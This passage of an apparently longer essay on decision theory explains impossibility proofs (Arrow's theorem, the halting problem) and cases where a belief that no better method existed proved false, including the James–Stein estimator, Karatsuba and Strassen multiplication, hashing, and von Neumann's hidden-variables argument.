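People who fail to find something sometimes go on to prove that it does not exist, and their earlier estimate of its likelihood then no longer matters. Two well-known examples concern general procedures, as the question about decision rules does. In 1948 the American economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and found that no rule could meet a short list of requirements. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure could answer every question of a certain kind about logic.

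### The Condorcet cycle

Suppose three friends want to spend a day together and rank the possible outings as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | beach | museum | cinema |
| Ben | museum | cinema | beach |
| Cal | cinema | beach | museum |

The beach beats the museum in a majority vote because Ann and Cal prefer it. The museum beats the cinema because Ann and Ben prefer it, and the cinema beats the beach because Ben and Cal prefer it. Each friend's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever outing the friends choose, two of them would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in 1785.

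His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a points system, which cannot produce a cycle. With four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. Suppose Ann ranks the options beach, museum, cinema, park, while Ben and Cal both rank them museum, beach, cinema, park. The museum gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points and the beach gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. But if Ann moves the museum to the bottom of her list, it gets only 9 points and the beach wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Ann can therefore get her way by lying about the museum. Borda supposedly replied to this objection that he had designed his system for honest people.

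According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied the properties of particular procedures, whereas Arrow started from the properties and asked which procedures had them.

### Arrow's search

In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow described how he came to this work. As a graduate student, he was trying to describe how a firm with several owners chooses its investments. He supposed that owners with different expectations would decide by a majority of shares. After a couple of tries, he saw that the firm's preferences might not be transitive. He thought this was well known, and found it a nuisance because it spoiled his theory.

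Arrow returned to the problem in the summer of 1948 at the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. People there were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, using models in which each country had a utility function. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher, asked Arrow what that could mean, since a country is not an individual. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with the question, and Helmer asked him to write an explanation.

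Arrow looked for a way to combine individual rankings. He knew that majority voting would lead to trouble, but he saw it as one of very many possible rules and assumed that he just had to be more ingenious. He wrote down other rules, probably including Borda's, and at some point tried to go through all the possible rules systematically. He could not have finished, because there are astronomically many even for three people and three options. About a week later he showed a colleague a first proof that his requirements were incompatible. Arrow did not say that his failed attempts had made him suspect this, though the order of events suggests it.

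Arrow recalled a second failure more explicitly. His first proof assumed that no individual could settle the choice between even one pair of options. He expected that a rule would be possible if one person could decide between, say, the beach and the museum, and another between the museum and the cinema. He thought an example would be easy to construct, and wanted one only to make his explanation clearer. But he found that if the group's preferences are transitive, a person who decides one pair decides the others too. One night when he was not sleeping well, he saw the whole proof, which only had to assume that no single person decides everything.

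### The theorem and its proof

Arrow considered rules that take a ranking of the options from each of a finite number of people, with ties allowed, and return a preference for the group. In their modern form, his conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties. It compares every pair of options and is transitive.
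- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's preference between two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preference between any two options is always the group's preference too, whatever the others want.

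Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting produces no ordering when preferences form a cycle, and Borda's system violates independence, as Ann's manoeuvre showed.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a four-step proof that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator.

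First, suppose every voter puts option B either first or last. Then the group must put B first or last too, even if the voters are evenly divided. If it did not, it would rank some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other option C. Now let every voter move C above A. They can do this without changing how they rank either option against B, because B is at one end of each list. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity it ranks A at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto the group must do so too, which is a contradiction.

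Second, suppose every voter starts with B last, so the group ranks B last too. The voters then move B from last place to first, one at a time. Once they have all done so, the group must rank B first. By the first step, the group can never rank B anywhere in between, so B jumps from last to first in the group's ranking when one particular voter, called the pivotal voter, moves it.

Third, suppose the pivotal voter ranks A above B and B above C, while the voters who moved before her have B first and those who come after her have B last:

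| | Earlier voters | Pivotal voter | Later voters | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before her move | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| Just after her move | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| New case | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

In the new case, everyone ranks A against B as they did just before her move, when the group put B last, so the group prefers A to B. Everyone ranks B against C as they did just after her move, when the group put B first, so the group prefers B to C. By transitivity, the group prefers A to C, as the pivotal voter does, however the others rank those two options. By independence, this holds wherever people place B. The pivotal voter is therefore a dictator over every pair of options that does not include B.

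Fourth, repeating the argument with C in place of B produces a voter who is a dictator over every pair that does not include C, such as A and B. But when the pivotal voter moved B to the top of her list, she reversed the group's preference between A and B while everyone else's ranking stayed the same. She could not have done this if someone else were the dictator over that pair, so she must be that dictator. The same reasoning applies to every other pair that includes B, so she is a dictator over all the options and the rule violates the fifth condition.

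Arrow's proof uses no facts about majority voting, Borda's system or any other particular rule, so it applies equally to a rule that nobody has thought of and that takes a thousand pages to write down.

A proof can contain a mistake, and Arrow's original one did. Julian Blau pointed out the error in print in 1957, several years after the book that made Arrow famous. Arrow had stated the theorem more generally than his argument allowed, and he saw at once that he could repair it by assuming that the rule handles every combination of rankings. He told Kelly how easy it is to go wrong on "things that seem so airtight". But Blau could find the mistake by checking the steps, and others can check the corrected version, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether the people who conducted a failed search shared a blind spot.

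### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow first called his result an impossibility theorem, but renamed it a possibility theorem because his boss, Tjalling Koopmans, thought "impossibility" was too pessimistic. The theorem excludes only rules that meet all five of its conditions, so there are several ways around it.

One way is to require the rule to work only when people's preferences have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing a temperature for their porridge. Papa prefers hot to warm and warm to cold, Mama has the opposite order, and Baby likes warm best and cold least. In majority votes, warm beats both others and hot beats cold, so there is no cycle. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options can be placed on a scale where each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it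 in either direction. Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The three friends' preferences fit no such scale, because whichever outing we put in the middle is somebody's least favourite.

Another way is to ask people for more than a ranking. Amartya Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers each option is not enough. Suppose lotteries of von Neumann's kind give Ann a utility of 3 for the beach and 1 for the museum, and Ben a utility of 1 for the beach and 2 for the museum. The beach then totals 4 and the museum 3. But multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 describes his preferences equally well, and the totals become 13 for the beach and 21 for the museum. The totals can't rank the options until someone specifies how a unit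 of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's.

If we can make such comparisons, Arrow's conditions become compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives two examples. If we can compare units of utility between people, the group can add up everyone's utilities. If we can compare only levels, so that we know who is worse off than whom, the group can rank the options by how well off the worst-off person would be. The second rule does not use strength of preference, so the missing element in Arrow's framework was a way of comparing one person with another.

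Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki found another way round the theorem in 2007. Voters grade each option, for example as good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the grades, because a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies if their standards may differ widely. Arrow's own theorem covers only rules that use rankings, and late in life he acknowledged that it did not cover grading.

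Relaxing some of the conditions allows only rules that are not much better than dictatorship. For instance, one might require the group's strict preferences to be transitive but not its ties. Allan Gibbard showed that, under the remaining conditions, some set of people can then decide anything if they agree, and each of them can veto any preference of the whole group.

Independence attracts the most criticism of Arrow's conditions. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea and blames it on economists' uncritical enthusiasm for logical positivism, a philosophy that distrusted whatever people could not observe. Arrow had doubts too. Almost forty years after his proof, when Kelly asked which open problem he would most like to see solved, Arrow chose finding a weaker version of independence, and said he hoped that a good rule would then turn out to be possible.

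### Hilbert's decision problem

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the German mathematician David Hilbert asking for a procedure that would determine in a finite number of operations whether any given formula of logic is valid. A formula is valid if it is true whatever its terms stand for. For example, "If every dog barks and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks" is valid because it stays true if we replace dogs, barking and Rex with anything else. If a formula only joins whole sentences with words such as "and", "or" and "not", we can check it by trying every combination of true and false, which means 1,024 combinations for ten sentences. But this does not work for formulas with "every" and "some", since these may be about infinitely many things.

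If someone had found the procedure Hilbert wanted, mathematicians could have recognised it without defining "procedure", by seeing that its instructions left nothing to judgement. To prove that no such procedure existed, they needed to show something about all procedures, including those nobody had described, which they could not do without an exact definition. Some mathematicians, including John von Neumann, suspected that mathematical thought was too free for any such procedure to capture, but nobody could yet prove it.

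Turing supplied a definition by describing a machine that moves along a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a finite table of instructions. For each state and each symbol being read, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing claimed that such machines can do anything "purely mechanical", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*.

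The thesis is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, who proposed an equivalent definition at about the same time. It equates an exact idea with an informal one, so it is not a theorem. Logicians accept it partly because other attempts to define a mechanical procedure turned out to cover exactly the same procedures. Turing stated Hilbert's problem in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* (the German word means "decision problem"). In one version, the question is whether a general process can determine if a formula is provable, and in the other, it is whether a machine can. The two are equivalent if the thesis is true, but only the second is exact enough for a proof that the answer is no.

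### The diagonal argument

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, showed that Hilbert's problem has no solution. The usual modern version of his argument is about whether computer programs ever stop, which can be hard to tell. A short program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it reached one that was not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether this program would stop would settle a question that mathematicians have worked on since the eighteenth century. The halting problem is to write a tester that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

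The proof uses the fact that a program is a piece of text, so we can give it as input to another program, or even to itself. A program that counts letters, for example, can count the letters in its own text.

1. Assume that someone has written a tester. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use the tester to write another program, the reverser. Given the text of a program, the reverser first applies the tester to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
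3. If the answer is "stops", the reverser goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", the reverser stops.
4. Now run the reverser on its own text. If the tester answers that it stops, it runs forever. If the tester answers that it runs forever, it stops.
5. Either way the tester is wrong, which contradicts the assumption. So there is no such tester.

The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table. Imagine a list of all possible programs, with a row for each program and a column for each program's text as input. The first few entries might be:

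| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | stops | runs forever | stops |
| Program 2 | stops | stops | runs forever |
| Program 3 | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever |
| Reverser | runs forever | runs forever | stops |

The reverser does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on for every program on the list. But if the tester existed, the reverser would be a program, and the list contains every program.

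If we add the correct answer about the reverser to the tester as a special case, we get a different tester. We can then build a new reverser from that tester, and the tester will be wrong about it. Like the proof of Arrow's theorem, this argument does not depend on how the proposed method works, so it applies even to testers that nobody has written yet.

The result about Hilbert's problem follows because logic can describe what machines do. Turing showed how to write, for any machine, a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a certain symbol. A procedure that decided which formulas are provable would therefore also decide which machines print the symbol, and Turing had already shown by a diagonal argument that no machine can decide this.

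### Testers that sometimes give no answer

The proof rules out a tester that always answers and is always right, but many testers are useful even though they can't settle every case. One runs the program and answers "stops" if it stops. It is never wrong, but it never answers if the program runs forever. Another gives up after a million steps and answers "don't know". A better one first looks for patterns that guarantee the program stops, such as having no loops or repeated calls, or having only one loop, which counts down from a number to zero.

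We can also narrow the class of programs to those with a fixed amount of memory and no further input. The memory of such a program can be in only finitely many states. A tester with more memory can run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. This always gives the right answer, though for a modern computer the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

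The diagonal argument also shows that every tester that never gives a wrong answer can be improved. We build the reverser from such a tester as before, but also make it run forever if the answer is "don't know". When we ask about the reverser's behaviour on its own text, the tester cannot answer "stops" or "runs forever", because either answer would be wrong. So it answers "don't know" or never answers, and in both cases the reverser runs forever. "Runs forever" is therefore a correct answer that the tester did not give, and we can add it as a special case. The new tester gives every "stops" or "runs forever" answer the old one gave and one more, so it dominates the old one.

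The same argument therefore proves both that no tester is perfect and that every tester can be improved. So the impossibility of a perfect tester does not imply that the best tester in use cannot be improved.

### What an impossibility proof needs

Arrow and Turing could prove their results because they first fixed a class of candidates and a standard of success. Arrow considered all rules that turn individual rankings into a group preference, and required them to meet the five conditions. Turing considered all machines that fit his definition, and required a correct answer in every case. Each could then derive a contradiction from just the assumption that some candidate succeeded, so the proofs cover even candidates that nobody has tried.

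Arrow's failed attempts to find a satisfactory voting rule led him to his theorem, but the proof does not use them as premises. Someone who had never heard of majority voting could follow the proof and accept it. Without the proof, his few failed attempts would have been weak evidence that no such rule exists.

The proofs also show what people could give up. A group can use Borda's system if it gives up independence, and a programmer can have a reliable tester if it is allowed to sometimes not answer. Seventy failed attempts at a voting rule would not have revealed which requirement was causing the trouble, because each might have failed for a different reason.

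The claim that no decision rule is better than maximisation is a comparison between rules, unlike either result. Arrow proved that no voting rule meets all his conditions, not that majority voting or any other rule is the best of those that fall short. Similarly, even if someone proved that no decision rule could satisfy everything people have wanted from one, maximisation might still be worse than some other imperfect rule.

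A closer comparison is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 about votes between two options. He showed that majority voting is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the votes, so that one changed vote is enough to break a tie. For anyone who accepts all four requirements, this establishes that no other rule is as good. But a jury that convicts only if two thirds of its members agree deliberately treats the two options differently, because it presumes that the defendant is innocent, so May's theorem gives it no reason to change. Similarly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports maximisation only for those who accept its axioms.

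Whether we can prove that no decision rule is better than maximisation depends on what we mean by "better". If it means a higher expected reward in a finite, known environment, or dominance in Wald's sense, the candidate rules and the standard for comparing them are both definite, and the proofs exist. For agents with limited computing power, we could make the question definite by specifying a computer, a time limit and a set of weighted test problems. People would then probably disagree about whether these were the right problems, as they disagree about Arrow's independence condition in voting.

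The class of decision rules is also less definite than it looks, because the description of a choice that a rule works from may or may not include the agent's earlier plans or other people's predictions of what the agent will do. Resolute choosers need to consider their earlier plans, and players in Newcomb's problem disagree about how to use the prediction. We could stipulate what the description includes, but a better rule might then use information we had excluded, as grading candidates uses information that Arrow's theorem excludes.

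The greatest obstacle to an impossibility proof is the standard of agreement with people's considered judgements. Nobody has specified which judgements a rule must fit or how much each one counts, so nobody can derive a contradiction from the assumption that some rule fits them better than maximisation does. A philosopher might still produce a rule that nearly everyone judged to be better. Hilbert's problem was in a similar position before 1936. Someone could have solved it by producing a procedure that everyone recognised as one, but nobody could have proved that there was none.

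## Beliefs that nothing better existed which proved false

In other cases, people believed that nothing better existed until somebody produced a better alternative. Most of the examples below are methods of calculation. The example closest to the question about maximisation is a statistical rule for estimating averages, because statisticians judged that rule by dominance.

### The sample mean

Suppose you want to estimate several unrelated quantities, such as the average weight of a breed of sheep, the average rainfall in a town and the average length of a phone call. You have one measurement of each, with a random error that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and you choose the units so that each error has a variance (average squared size) of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement, or the average of its measurements (the sample mean) if you have several. We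 can score a set of estimates by its total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the true values. For n quantities measured once each, the obvious estimates have an expected total squared error of n, whatever the true values are.

Statisticians had relied on this method since the time of Carl Friedrich Gauss, and theorems supported it. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, note that it has the smallest expected error of all unbiased rules, which are right on average. It is also the best of all rules whose estimates rise by the same amount as the measurements when every measurement rises by a fixed amount. It was natural to think that the method was also admissible, meaning that no other rule dominated it. Wald tried to prove a result of this kind in 1939, but James and Stein found his proof unconvincing because he changed the order of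 two integrations without justification. By 1951 other statisticians had sound proofs that the method is admissible for estimating a single quantity.

Charles Stein, an American statistician, tried to extend the result to three or more quantities. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, calls these attempts fruitless. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, then proved that another rule dominates the usual method for three or more quantities, although the usual method is admissible for one or two. He thanked his colleagues John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to break down his "conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible". Brown and Zhao (2012) quote another statistician who was "stunned with disbelief" when Stein told him.

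The usual method fails because random errors make the measurements more spread out than the true values. Suppose you measure ten quantities, and the squares of the measurements add up to 40. The errors contribute about 10 of that on average, so the squares of the true values probably add up to about 30. If you use the measurements as your estimates, they will probably be too far from zero overall.

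In 1961 Stein and his student Willard James published a simple formula that corrects this. If xᵢ is the measurement of quantity i, and S is the sum of the squares of all n measurements, then

estimate of quantity i = (1 − (n − 2)/S) × xᵢ

In the example, you multiply every measurement by 1 − 8/40, or 0.8. This shrinks the estimates more than is needed to reduce the sum of their squares to 30, because the errors have also changed the measurements' relative sizes.

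The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof that the new rule dominates the old one. For any smooth enough rule, the expected total squared error is D − n + 2R, where n is the number of measurements. D is the expected sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the measurements, and R is the expected sum of the rates at which each estimate changes with its own measurement.

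| | D | R | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 0 | n | n |
| James–Stein rule | average of (n − 2)²/S | n − average of (n − 2)²/S | n − average of (n − 2)²/S |

Since S is always positive, the James–Stein rule has a lower expected error than the usual method whenever n is at least 3, whatever the true values are. If all the true values are zero, the average of 1/S is 1/(n − 2), so the expected error is n − (n − 2), or 2. With ten quantities, the usual method has an expected error of 10. The error of the James–Stein rule rises towards 10 as the true values move away from zero, but never reaches it. With two quantities, the formula leaves the measurements unchanged.

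The James–Stein rule moves the measurements towards zero, but it would still dominate the usual rule if it moved them towards any other set of values chosen in advance. This choice is arbitrary, which may be why nobody had found the rule earlier. The theorems in favour of the usual rule compared it only with rules that were unbiased or that favoured no particular values, whereas the James–Stein rule is biased and favours the chosen values.

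The idea behind it was much older. Stigler (1990), in *Galtonian Perspective on Shrinkage Estimators*, points out that Francis Galton knew in the 1880s that predicting a measurement from a true value is different from predicting a true value from a measurement. A player with an exceptional score, for example, was probably lucky as well as good. The usual method treats the two predictions as the same.

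### The baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the rule on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average, the share of his attempts that produced a hit, over his first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. From these they estimated his average for the rest of the season. Their version of the rule moves the estimates towards the average of all 18 players instead of towards zero. These are five of the players:

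| | First 45 attempts | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates. The James–Stein estimates were closer to the later results for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, as a hard test, and he was one of the three players for whom the James–Stein estimate did worse than the early average.

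The theorem is about the total error, which can fall when Munson's poor start affects our estimate for Clemente, or even when rainfall affects an estimate of the weight of sheep, absurd as that seems. Stein noted that someone who wants only one of the quantities gains nothing from the others, and that some estimates must get worse for some true values. In a simulation reported in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. The James–Stein rule reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth quantity, from 1.08 to 2.04.

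Statisticians were slow to adopt the rule. Efron and Morris list several reasons, including distrust of total squared error as a measure, long experience of the old method working well, and a feeling that the gains could not be worth the trouble. Even Tukey, who had helped change Stein's mind, said in 1972 that the savings in practice would not exceed 10 per cent. But the new methods reduced the squared error by more than half in each of the three problems Efron and Morris tried.

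Johnstone describes how Lawrence Brown showed in 1966 that, for many other probability distributions and measures of error, the usual method is admissible for one quantity and inadmissible for three or more. This ruled out the suspicion some people had that the result was a quirk of squaring the errors. In 1974, Brown and Martin Fox published the proof that the method is generally admissible for two quantities.

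### How the better estimate resembles maximisation

The James–Stein rule is closer to maximisation than the usual method, which it dominates. Someone who wants the total squared error to be small, and who thinks that the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, maximises expected utility by multiplying every measurement by 1 − 1/(A + 1). The James–Stein rule replaces 1/(A + 1) with (n − 2)/S, and on those assumptions the two are equal on average. So the rule does roughly what the maximiser does, but estimates A from the measurements instead of starting with a belief about it. With ten quantities and A equal to 1, the expected error is 5 for a maximiser who knows A, 6 for the James–Stein rule and 10 for the usual method.

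The maximiser's estimates approach those of the usual method as A grows without limit. But no probability distribution spreads evenly over all numbers, so the usual method is a limit of maximising policies and does not itself maximise expected utility for any prior. Stein did not set out to defend maximisation, and he had a lifelong aversion to the "cult of Bayes", according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2017). Yet one of his best-known theorems is that every admissible procedure is, roughly, a limit of maximising ones.

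Stein's discovery is a poor precedent for a rule that beats maximisation, because he compared two policies by the maximiser's own measure. Expected squared error is an expected utility with the sign reversed. But his discovery does show that experts can be wrong about the general case even when they have an exact standard, more than a century of experience and a proof of the simplest case.

The new rule could itself be improved. If S is less than n − 2, the formula multiplies the measurements by a negative number, which turns positive measurements into negative estimates. Efron and Morris note that replacing this negative number with zero gives a lower expected error, whatever the true values are.

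### Multiplying long numbers

To multiply two n-digit numbers, the school method multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² small multiplications. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that in any method the number of steps grows at least in proportion to n². According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, people had used the ordinary method for about 4,000 years, and Kolmogorov thought someone would have found a better one by then if it existed. Slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2019) date the conjecture to 1956.

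Kolmogorov argued from the failure to find a faster method, but hardly anyone had looked for one. Few people needed to multiply numbers with hundreds of digits before there were computers, and Gauss, who was capable of finding a faster method, did not consider the problem. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had suspected the limit since antiquity. If so, the suspicion was vague, because they did not yet study how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the length of the numbers.

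Kolmogorov presented his conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in the autumn of 1960. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, tried to prove it, and in less than a week found that the procedure he had planned to use in the proof was a faster way to multiply.

To see how it works, take 32 × 54. The school method needs four small multiplications: 3 × 5, 3 × 4, 2 × 5 and 2 × 4. But the answer depends only on the sum of the middle two, because both count tens. Karatsuba's idea was to get this sum with one multiplication instead of two:

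- 3 × 5 = 15
- 2 × 4 = 8
- (3 + 2) × (5 + 4) = 45, and 45 − 15 − 8 = 22

The answer is 15 hundreds, 22 tens and 8 units, or 1,728. The method also works if we replace the four digits with long blocks of digits, and we can use it again for each of the three smaller multiplications. Doubling the length of the numbers then multiplies the work by about three instead of four. For numbers of 1,024 digits, the school method takes about 1,050,000 single-digit multiplications, while Karatsuba's takes about 59,000 plus some extra additions.

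Karatsuba recalled that Kolmogorov was very agitated because the result contradicted his very plausible conjecture. But Kolmogorov accepted it, explained the method at the next meeting and ended the seminar. He also presented the method for publication in *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962). Mathematicians have since found much faster methods. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven described one that takes a number of steps proportional to n times the logarithm of n.

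### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The ordinary method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. For n×n matrices, it takes n³.

In the 1960s a proof seemed to support the usual way of multiplying matrices. V. V. Klyuyev and N. I. Kokovkin-Shcherbak had shown that the usual way of solving a system of linear equations, a closely related task, is the best of all methods that operate only on whole rows and columns. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. He also used it to solve equations faster, with a method that did not keep rows and columns whole. By some accounts he had been trying to prove that eight multiplications were necessary.

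Suppose the first matrix has a and b in its top row, and the second has f and h in its right-hand column. The top right entry of the result is af + bh. Strassen's method obtains it as

a(f − h) + (a + b)h

This also takes two multiplications, but the method uses a(f − h) again for the bottom right entry and (a + b)h again for the top left one. By sharing products this way, it needs only seven multiplications for all four entries. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that no method can use fewer.

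We can multiply two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications by treating each as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks and using Strassen's method at both levels. Winograd's proof does not imply that 49 is the minimum, because a method for 4×4 matrices need not work in two such stages. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, a program that improves algorithms by repeatedly altering and testing them, had found a method that takes 48 multiplications and works for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can involve the square root of −1). Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, then achieved 48 without complex numbers.

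Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives 48 as the smallest known number of multiplications for both kinds of arithmetic, and 47 for binary arithmetic, in which 1 + 1 = 0. It adds that few people believe 48 is the minimum. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists a 2026 variant that also uses 48 multiplications but needs fewer total operations for large matrices.

How long the record of 49 lasted depends on which methods count. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) mentions an older method of Winograd's that also takes 48 multiplications. It relies on xy equalling yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so we cannot apply it repeatedly to the blocks of a large matrix as we can Strassen's. The AlphaEvolve paper described finding a method with fewer than 49 multiplications as a problem that had been open for 56 years, and MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4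 Matrix Multiplication Result* criticises the paper for giving readers a misleading impression.

### Storing items in a hash table

A hash table stores items in a computer's memory so that the computer can find them quickly. In one version, called uniform hashing, the computer tries the table's slots in a random order specific to each item and puts the item in the first free one. To find the item later, it tries the slots in the same order. If a fraction δ of the slots is free, adding an item takes about 1/δ tries on average, or about 100 when the table is 99 per cent full.

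In *Uniform Hashing Is Optimal* (1985), the computer scientist Andrew Yao considered all methods in which each item takes the first free slot it tries and stays there. He proved that none of them needs significantly fewer tries than uniform hashing, averaged over all the items in the table. He also conjectured that none needs significantly fewer for the last item inserted, which is usually the hardest to place.

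Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul (2025), in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering*, disproved the conjecture after forty years. Their method divides the table into sections of decreasing size and tries a limited number of slots in each before moving to the next. The expected number of tries for the last item then grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/δ. If 1/δ rises from a thousand to a million, the squared logarithm grows fourfold, while the number of tries under uniform hashing grows a thousandfold.

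Yao's *theorem* covers only methods that always take the first free slot. Farach-Colton and colleagues also found a method that beats the theorem's limit by sometimes passing over a free slot. The average number of tries it needs to find an item stays below a fixed number however full the table is. They proved that, under the same conditions, no method can improve on either of theirs by more than a constant factor.

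It is hard to know how many people had tried to refute Yao's conjecture, since failed attempts rarely appear in print. Andrew Krapivin, who as an undergraduate began the work that refuted it, said he had not heard of the conjecture.

### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

An impossibility proof can also mislead people if they accept a premise too readily. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. In 1932 John von Neumann published an argument that seemed to exclude *hidden variables*, unobserved facts that would determine each result in advance without changing the predictions of quantum mechanics.

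One of von Neumann's premises was that the average value of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their average values. In quantum mechanics this is true even of quantities that nobody can measure together. He assumed that it would also be true if the hidden variables had particular values. But each quantity would then have a single definite value, so the premise would require the value of the sum to equal the sum of the two values.

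The physicist John Bell used a simple example to show why definite values need not add up as the premise requires. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in one direction always gives 1 or −1, and so does measuring it in a perpendicular direction. Measuring the sum of the two requires a third experiment, with the apparatus pointing halfway between them, and always gives √2 or −√2. Two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can add up only to 2, 0 or −2, so definite values cannot satisfy the premise. But there was no good reason to expect the result of one experiment to be the sum of the results of two others.

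Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had criticised the premise in 1935, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. His theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics, so von Neumann's argument could not have excluded every theory with hidden variables. Bell published his explanation of the mistake in 1966. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub has since argued that von Neumann intended a narrower conclusion, in which case the mistake was mainly his readers'.

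For twenty years before Bohm's theory, many physicists thought that no hidden-variable theory could match the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory proved them wrong, though it does not show that hidden variables are better than the usual account. It has the unwelcome feature that distant particles can affect one another instantly, and Bell proved in 1964 that any hidden-variable theory that matches those predictions must allow something similar.

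### Warning signs in the case of maximisation

We cannot use these cases to estimate how often such beliefs prove false, because they include only beliefs that did. But they suggest what to look for when examining the belief that no decision rule is better than maximisation.

A belief that nothing better exists is more suspect when few people have tried to refute it. Kolmogorov could point out that people had multiplied numbers for thousands of years, but they had spent almost none of that time trying to do it in fewer steps. Maximisation is in a stronger position on this point because, since Allais, its critics have devised counterexamples and published complete rival rules, which other philosophers have examined closely.

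However, Stein and Karatsuba each overturned the belief that nothing better existed while trying to prove it. Attempting a proof can be an effective way to search, because it forces people to consider every candidate and shows them where the argument fails. Decision theorists have attempted such proofs for dominance and for the axioms. They cannot do so for a standard as inexact as agreement with our considered judgements, so the search for a better rule by that standard has lacked this method.

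Another sign is a restriction on the candidates that people have not noticed or have stopped noticing. In several of these cases, the usual method dealt with each part of a problem separately, though what is best for each part need not be best for the whole. The sample mean estimates each quantity from its own measurements, the school method works out every product of two digits even when only a sum of them matters, and uniform hashing gives each item the first free slot without regard to later items.

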